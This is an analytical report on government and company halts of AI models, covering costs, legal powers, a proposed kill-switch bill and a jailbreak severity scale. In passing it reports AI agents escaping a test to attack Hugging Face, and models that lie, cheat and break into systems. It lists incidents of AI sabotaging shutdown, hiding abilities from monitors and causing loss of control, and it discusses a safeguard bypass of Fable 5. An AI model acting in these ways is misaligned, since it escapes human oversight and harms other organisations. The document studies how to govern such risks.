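*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what losing access to AI would be like. The researchers asked frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without any large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The participants put off or abandoned tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long work would take. One described himself as a developer who couldn't catch a bug. Another said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week.

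Some participants also felt that they understood their work better and it was more their own. The study had only ten participants, all chosen because they relied heavily on AI, so it cannot show how common these reactions would be. It does suggest that a halt on use would do more harm the longer people have had the technology, because they come to depend on it. ChatGPT had been out for only four months when Italy's ban began.

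### Where AI use and development would move

Much of what a halt stops may continue somewhere else, with less supervision.

When a halt removes one model, customers move to another developer's. The halt then helps only if the replacement is safer, which was doubtful for Fable 5. A halt on the use of all models in the class would prevent this switching, but a halt on training would not, since existing models would stay on sale.

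A halt on using AI would deprive a law-abiding hospital of it but hardly affect a criminal who already had a copy of an open-weight model. A halt on training would prevent new releases but leave those already released in circulation.

Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs, perhaps remotely, with developers in countries that had not paused. Developers subject to the pause might rent computers in those countries, and the governments there would have a chance to catch up. No country has imposed such a pause, so these predictions remain untested.

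Better training methods would help anyone who kept training AI during a halt. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a halted leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Estimates vary widely, and if the compute needed fell sixtyfold each year, the fastest rate mentioned earlier, the developer with a tenth would need only about seven months. A halt would probably slow progress on training methods, because researchers need compute for experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up.

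Governments would struggle to detect secret work on training methods, which needs no conspicuous buildings. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty banning it, because the treaty had no effective means of verification. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, though probably not for decades.

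**Work inside the company.** The June order restricted access to two models but did not forbid Anthropic to train others. Such a halt reduces a developer's income, and so perhaps its incentive to build more, but it also reduces outside scrutiny. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 because they could use the model. The most capable model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that no customer had used, so a halt on deployment would not have prevented the attack.

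### Delay, defence and a sudden jump

The main harm from a halt on training would be delay. If more capable AI would have found a treatment for a disease, people would die while waiting for it, and nobody would know which people. This harm is less visible than a closed school, but it could be very large.

Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that weighs delay against safety for people alive today. It assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly extend lives, so people lose out if they die of something else first. In a simplified version, let b be the chance of dying of other causes during a year's delay, and let p be the risk of an AI catastrophe after that year of safety work. Then:

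Chance of a good outcome = (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and so an 80% chance of a good outcome. A delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome.

| Risk from other causes in a year (b) | AI risk after a year's delay (p) | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for an average person | 19% | 80.4% |
| 0.75% | 19.5% | 79.9% |
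| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for an average person | 19% | 79.0% |
| 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for civilisation as a whole | 19.5% | 80.4% |

The value of a halt depends on how quickly the year's safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom concludes that people alive today should generally want a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations, for whom the relevant danger is another catastrophe that ends civilisation, and finds a longer delay easier to justify. But he argues that, because waiting has drawbacks, a halt isn't necessarily worthwhile when the AI risk is very low or has stopped falling.

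The other dangers could also grow during a halt. Existing AI may make it easier to create a biological weapon, and defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. A halt that also covered the use of AI would weaken defenders further, since attackers could keep their open-weight copies.

In 2023 opponents also argued that a pause would harm safety research by limiting it to models no stronger than GPT-4. They pointed out that researchers had made little progress before they had capable language models to test their ideas on. The argument is somewhat weaker now, because a halt today would leave researchers with far more capable models to study, including some that lie, cheat and break into other companies' systems. But researchers still couldn't observe faults that appear only in the next generation of models.

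A halt could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends, often called an overhang. If developers stopped training for two years while factories kept making chips, the world's AI computing power might grow tenfold, on the forecast mentioned earlier. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every eight months, it would fall to an eighth over the same period. The first training run after the halt could then use the equivalent of 80 times as much compute as the last one before it. Without a halt, developers would have reached that level through several intermediate models. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production or raising the permitted level in steps. Carlsmith favours restraint that continues at each new level of capability over a single pause that ends all at once.

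A country that halts alone can also lose its lead. If it is eight months ahead and its rival keeps going at the same pace, the rival will catch up in about eight months. An international halt would avoid this in principle, but inspectors might need to see a leading developer's methods, which could then leak to its competitors. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian government would end up with the most powerful AI, and thinks advocates of restraint have sometimes been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

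He worries most that an international halt could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft made by others. Rival countries have no such neutral authority. They might merge their AI projects into one or leave enforcement to the strongest country. Searching the world for secret research could also require frightening levels of surveillance. But an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with overwhelming power, and a halt would give people more time to prevent that.

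### Would one halt make the next one easier?

Some people who accept that AI development may need to stop would rather wait. They think the public will tolerate only so much disruption, so governments should save a halt for when it matters most. If an early halt causes a lot of disruption and no visible disaster follows, people may oppose the next one.

Supporters of an early halt reply that nobody will recognise the last safe moment, and that governments need time to win support, negotiate and train inspectors. A first halt would leave inspectors and legal powers in place. It would also show people who dislike AI, but think no one can stop it, that governments can act.

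The pandemic is a counterexample to the idea that practice always helps. Before 2020, few people objected in principle to strong measures against a deadly epidemic. Using those measures divided opinion, and opponents have since had years to organise. One reply is that lockdowns kept people from work, school and funerals, while a halt on training would barely affect daily life. That would probably mean less public anger. But the losses would fall heavily on AI companies and their investors, who have the money and motive to resist, while most people who lost future benefits would not know it.

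Britain's lockdowns don't clearly support either side. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the governments did not act promptly in the autumn of 2020, even though they had already imposed one lockdown. But infection data from around the later lockdowns suggest that the public had not entirely stopped cooperating.

The AI halts of 2026 offer some early support for the view that practice helps. Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the second halt was much less disruptive. Four weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the government for better tools to slow AI development. The order may have had little to do with their request, since Axios attributes the momentum for a slowdown mainly to the summer's rapid and unsettling advances in AI.

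Both halts were short and people could still use good substitutes, so they did not test how much disruption people would accept. Carlsmith warns that a badly designed halt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. The order against Fable 5 is a risky precedent in this respect because the public evidence for the danger is thin.

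## Who may order a halt, on what evidence, and when does it end?

Few governments have a clear legal power to halt an AI model that people are already using, and none of the AI laws and policies that Perez surveyed specifies who may let a halted system return. Public-health law has dealt with similar questions for more than a century. It requires a finding about the person before officials quarantine someone, and a finding about the epidemic before a government orders everyone to stay at home. A finding about the epidemic is much harder for an individual to contest, so a clear end matters more for a general order.

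### Findings about a person and findings about a situation

Under US federal rules, a person in quarantine can ask for a medical review after the 72-hour reassessment, bring witnesses, and ask a court to release her. If she proves that she never met the infected person, officials lose their reason for holding her. A Californian under the stay-at-home order of March 2020 had no such argument, because the order did not depend on anything about her. She could argue only that the governor lacked the power to issue the order or that it went further than the epidemic justified.

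US judges usually approached such claims through *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 Supreme Court case. During a smallpox outbreak, Cambridge required its residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined five dollars. The Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. It held that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that judges should intervene only if a measure has no real or substantial relation to public health or plainly invades fundamental rights. Courts would still have to stop officials who acted too arbitrarily or went too far beyond what safety required. The opinion mentioned quarantine as a lawful but temporary restriction, under which officials may hold a healthy-looking passenger from an infected ship until an inspection shows that the danger has passed.

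The quarantine struck down in *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900) went too far. After San Francisco's health officials attributed several deaths to bubonic plague, the city sealed off about twelve blocks of Chinatown, where more than 10,000 people lived. In practice, the quarantine confined the Chinese residents and left white residents of the same area free to move. A federal judge ended it within weeks because it discriminated by race and was likely to make an outbreak worse by shutting thousands of healthy people in with anyone who was infected. The city could have isolated the affected houses instead. The judge also doubted that there was any plague in the city. He was wrong, and the outbreak lasted until 1904 and killed more than 100 people, but the quarantine was still a bad response.

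The order against Anthropic in June 2026 had a similar fault, since nationality is no better evidence of misuse than ancestry was of plague. That doesn't make the order unlawful, because export-control law openly treats foreigners differently from citizens.

In *County of Butler v. Wolf* (2020), a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that the state's stay-at-home order, business closures and limits on gatherings were unconstitutional. He rejected the idea that a lockdown is simply a large quarantine. Pennsylvania law allowed quarantine only for people exposed to a disease, and only for as long as the disease usually takes to appear, whereas the stay-at-home order applied to everyone and had no fixed end. The state had also let "life-sustaining" businesses stay open without ever settling on a written definition of the term.

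An appeals court suspended the ruling within weeks. In August 2021 it vacated the judgment, which removed its legal force, because the restrictions had expired and left no live dispute. It never decided whether the judge was right, and many other courts had upheld similar orders. Emergency measures often end before the courts can settle whether they were lawful.

### Necessity, proportionality and the least restrictive means

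International human-rights law has a more detailed test. In 1984 a group of legal experts drew up the Siracusa Principles, which interpret the limits that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights places on governments. The Principles are not binding, but public-health lawyers often rely on them. A restriction needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. It must also be necessary, which means that it responds to a pressing need, is proportionate to its aim, and is no more restrictive than that aim requires. The government has to justify the restriction, and people must be able to challenge it.

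Proportionality and the least restrictive means are separate requirements. A town that could stop an outbreak by closing one school but closes all ten has not used the least restrictive means. If it closes one school for a year to prevent a dozen mild colds, that may be the least restrictive measure that works, but it is still disproportionate because it does more harm than good.

The least restrictive means can change as officials learn more or better tools become available. If the bypass of Fable 5 really was dangerous, withdrawing the model may have been the mildest effective response on 12 June, when no better block was ready. Once Anthropic had a classifier that stopped the technique, keeping the whole model offline would have been more restrictive than necessary.

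The Principles are stricter when a government suspends rights altogether in an emergency. The danger must then be actual or imminent, and fear of a potential danger is not enough. A class-wide halt on AI training would be based on that kind of fear. But such a halt would not confine anyone, so it seems reasonable to accept weaker evidence for it than for a lockdown. A halt on use would need stronger evidence than a halt on training, because it could deprive patients and businesses of services they already depend on.

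### Who has the power to halt an AI system

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI that were in force or adopted by 2026. Only seven contain a binding rule on halting AI, whether it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires systems to be built so that they can be stopped.

| Law | Who can or must act | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
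| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for general-purpose models; national authorities, providers and users, for high-risk systems | The Commission's judgment that it is necessary; a risk or a breach of the rules |
| Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea: Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A finding that a company broke its safety duties |
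| Vietnam: Law on AI | State agencies, developers and providers | A serious incident |
| China: measures of 2023 and 2026 (two laws) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, a major security threat, or refusal to correct a breach |
| California: AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | A customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Most of these triggers resemble the evidence for a quarantine, because they require a finding about a particular system or company. None of the seven laws gives anyone an explicit power to halt a whole class of models regardless of fault. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law are aimed at a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it.

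The EU's power over general-purpose models is the strongest of its kind. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is formally a request, but a company that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers a model's availability on the market, so it would not obviously apply to an internal prototype like the one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it gives no public authority the power to use it.

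The United States had set out its approach ten days before the order against Anthropic, in Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The executive order assigns tasks to many officials but does not specify who may halt a model. Its section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

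However, the order left agencies' existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them to send Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. An essay in Harvard Law Review gives reasons to doubt that this power covers access to a model. Under the export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights or source code. The department itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and decided in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

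The government could reply that a foreign developer can use a model's answers to train a copy. But a skilled engineer can similarly sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules still do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

No court has settled whether the order was legal. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the company's law firm. Pennsylvania's lockdown also ended before there was a lasting answer about whether it was legal.

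### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a dedicated power. It has not become law. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which includes:

- an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
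- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The response would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

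The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Only the company would have these appeal rights, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would have to find another legal route. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

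The bill would have helped little in either of the main events of summer 2026. Nobody knew of any harm from the bypass of Fable 5, and a user tricking a model is not clearly a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face looks much more like a covered incident, but the definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had reached another company's computers.

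Another gap comes from the bill's revenue threshold, which covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exclude any new model until the year after its release, because it would have no revenue from the year before. The Secretary could correct this by changing the definitions, which the bill requires the department to update every year.

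A legal power is also useless if the order goes to a company that can't carry it out. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, including the model, the server running the agent's program, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and stopping one can leave the rest running. No law in the survey covers the servers, chips or power supply. When the Conficker computer worm spread around the world in 2008, security companies and internet registries had to rely on a voluntary coalition to contain it, and any member could have left.

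Companies can halt their own models without any of these powers, but their commitments to do so are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the published safety policies of twelve developers. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, but a policy that says only that the developer "may consider" a pause is hard to break.

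### What evidence each halt should need

The table applies the public-health approach to the halts described earlier. Its standards are suggestions for what the law could require, since no existing law sets them out together.

| Halt | What officials or the company should have to show | What should end or narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a user | This user misused the model or is very likely to | A successful appeal, or a fixed period for minor misuse |
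| Block a capability | The capability gives people dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere | A narrower block that works as well |
| Withdraw a model | The model has a serious fault or bypass, and no narrower measure can contain it yet | A repair that outsiders have tested |
| Hold a model back before release | The model has a dangerous ability, and its safeguards are not ready | Safeguards that pass tests agreed in advance |
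| Halt a class | The class could cause severe harm, and nobody can reliably tell which systems are safe | Tests that can tell them apart, or safeguards that work for all of them |

A class-wide halt requires evidence about the limits of current knowledge. This kind of evidence is the easiest to produce when people know little, and the hardest for a company to rebut. Even if a developer shows that its model passed every test, the government can answer that the tests are not good enough. The government should therefore have to specify which tests would be good enough.

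For jailbreaks, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to work out a common standard. Their draft scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and models already available.
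- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix it soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

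Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to discover flaws in factory control software that no other model can find. The prompt works on the first attempt and on many programs. She reports it only to the developer. Capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization are all high, but discoverability is zero. The developer might reasonably keep the model in use while it trains a classifier.

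In March, before the classifier is ready, someone posts the prompt online. Discoverability rises to the maximum and the case for withdrawing the model becomes much stronger, although the model has not changed. By September, three rival models can find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, even though more people know about it than ever.

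That result makes sense for a decision about one model, because withdrawing it would no longer deprive attackers of anything. But if every model on the market can do the same dangerous thing, a jailbreak of any one of them scores zero, even though the models as a class may be more dangerous than before. The scale therefore cannot show whether halting all of them is justified. That would require comparing what attackers can do now with what they could do if none of the models were available.

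The emphasis on capability gain also suits the companies that drafted the scale. In June Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had done. On that evidence, the bypass would score at or near zero. The criterion is still sensible, but someone other than the developer should run the comparison. The draft also leaves open when a government should act. Anthropic has promised only that it would start deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to devastate a power grid.

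Developers also control much of the other evidence. A quarantine officer can send a doctor to examine the patient, but AI regulators usually depend on the company's own tests. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report serious safety incidents but do not give the officials who receive the reports power to stop the model. Perez proposes that businesses using high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. If a business supplied credible evidence, the authorities would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

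### The argument for starting broad

The argument for a general halt is strongest at the beginning, when officials know least and delay can do the most harm, as it did in England in March 2020. A government that halts too much can let the harmless activities resume later, but it can't undo an infection, recall published model weights or reverse a successful cyberattack.

This argument works when a halt would do less harm than the models would be expected to do without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a class of AI models has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that dangerous models would do 50 units of harm a week, and that a halt would do 2 units of harm a week. The expected harm without a halt is 0.1 × 50 = 5 units a week, so the halt is worthwhile even though the models are probably safe.

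Now suppose that researchers use the halt to test the class. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a dangerous class with probability s. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the class is dangerous falls to:

0.1 × (1 − s) / [0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9]

The halt should end once the expected weekly harm is below its weekly cost of 2 units.

| Weekly harm if the class is dangerous | Chance that the test detects danger (s) | Chance of danger after a clean test | Expected weekly harm | End the halt? |
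|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 6.3% | 3.1 | No |
| 50 | 80% | 2.2% | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 80% | 2.2% | 21.7 | No |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 1.1 | Yes |

A test that detects 80% of dangers is good enough to end the halt in the second row. In the third row, where the possible harm is 20 times greater, the test would have to detect just over 98%. The reasoning that justifies a general halt against a catastrophe can therefore keep it in force almost indefinitely. It is hard to imagine a test that would satisfy people who think the possible harm is human extinction.

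The argument also holds only if a halt produces better evidence. Lockdowns gave governments time to expand testing, though some used that time poorly. A halt on AI could reduce what people learn, because outside users find faults that a company's own tests miss. A government that starts with a broad halt should therefore require testing while it lasts and give outside researchers access to the halted models.

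### Why temporary powers last

The main objection to starting broad is that governments rarely give up emergency powers as readily as they take them. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic are an example. The law behind an earlier version of them expired in August 2001, and the president kept the rules in force by declaring a national emergency. The emergency was set to expire after a year, but he and his successors routinely renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

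Officials have reasons to keep renewing a halt. They will be blamed if they lift it and a disaster follows, whereas people who miss out on a better medicine or a new business because it lasted too long will probably never know. Companies whose models are exempt may also come to like the lack of competition.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments create crisis powers before they need them, with predefined triggers and democratic accountability. It notes that crises often lead to new rules, but not reliably to good ones. Legislators who set the limits before a crisis are more likely to think about how a halt ends than ministers who have a weekend to respond to a cyberattack.

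### Expiry dates, conditions and staged reopening

Lockdown orders differed in whether they had an end date and who reviewed them. California's stay-at-home order had no end date, and the state did not formally rescind it until June 2021, long after relaxing most of the rules. England's first lockdown regulations were due to expire after six months, but the government replaced them sooner, in July 2020. The health secretary had to review the restrictions at least every 21 days and end any that were no longer necessary, but he was also the minister who had imposed them. Pennsylvania's voters chose a stronger check in May 2021, when they amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

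Perez would apply a similar rule to emergency orders against AI systems. Each order would state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials produced new evidence that it was still needed. It would also specify the conditions for restarting the system and who may certify that the company has met them. Companies and others affected by an order could seek prompt review.

An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a halt, and if the halt also has a clear condition for ending, people can see what has to change. In December 2020 California introduced regional stay-at-home orders that began when less than 15% of a region's intensive-care capacity was free. They lasted at least three weeks and ended when the region was forecast to have at least 15% free four weeks later. Under the argument for an AI lockdown, the halt would end when people understand AI better and have better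 alignment techniques. Without a measure of either, opponents of AI could always say that the condition had not been met, and companies could say that it had.

For AI, a government could make the condition measurable by having researchers plant faults in some models. Independent examiners would then test the models without knowing which ones are faulty, and the share of planted faults they find would be an estimate of s in the formula. Once examiners find, say, 95% of planted faults, a law might allow a class-wide halt to narrow to models that have failed the test or not yet taken it. The estimate would be too high if real faults were harder to find than planted ones, so the government should also keep the power to withdraw a model that passed.

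The return of Anthropic's models in June and July 2026 shows how staged reopening can work, although no law required it. Approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the public regained Fable 5 only after Anthropic had added a new classifier. A government could likewise reopen a whole class of models to a few known users first, then extend access if no serious problem appears. As with the GPT-5.6 preview, the early stages would reveal little about deliberate misuse, so the government would also need hostile testing before it restored access for everyone.

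Perez describes some researchers' proposals for AI chips that stop working unless a regulator or the manufacturer periodically renews their authorisation. This reverses the default of an ordinary expiry clause, under which a halt ends if officials do nothing. A regulator that fell behind with its paperwork could therefore shut down a hospital's computers along with a dangerous training run.
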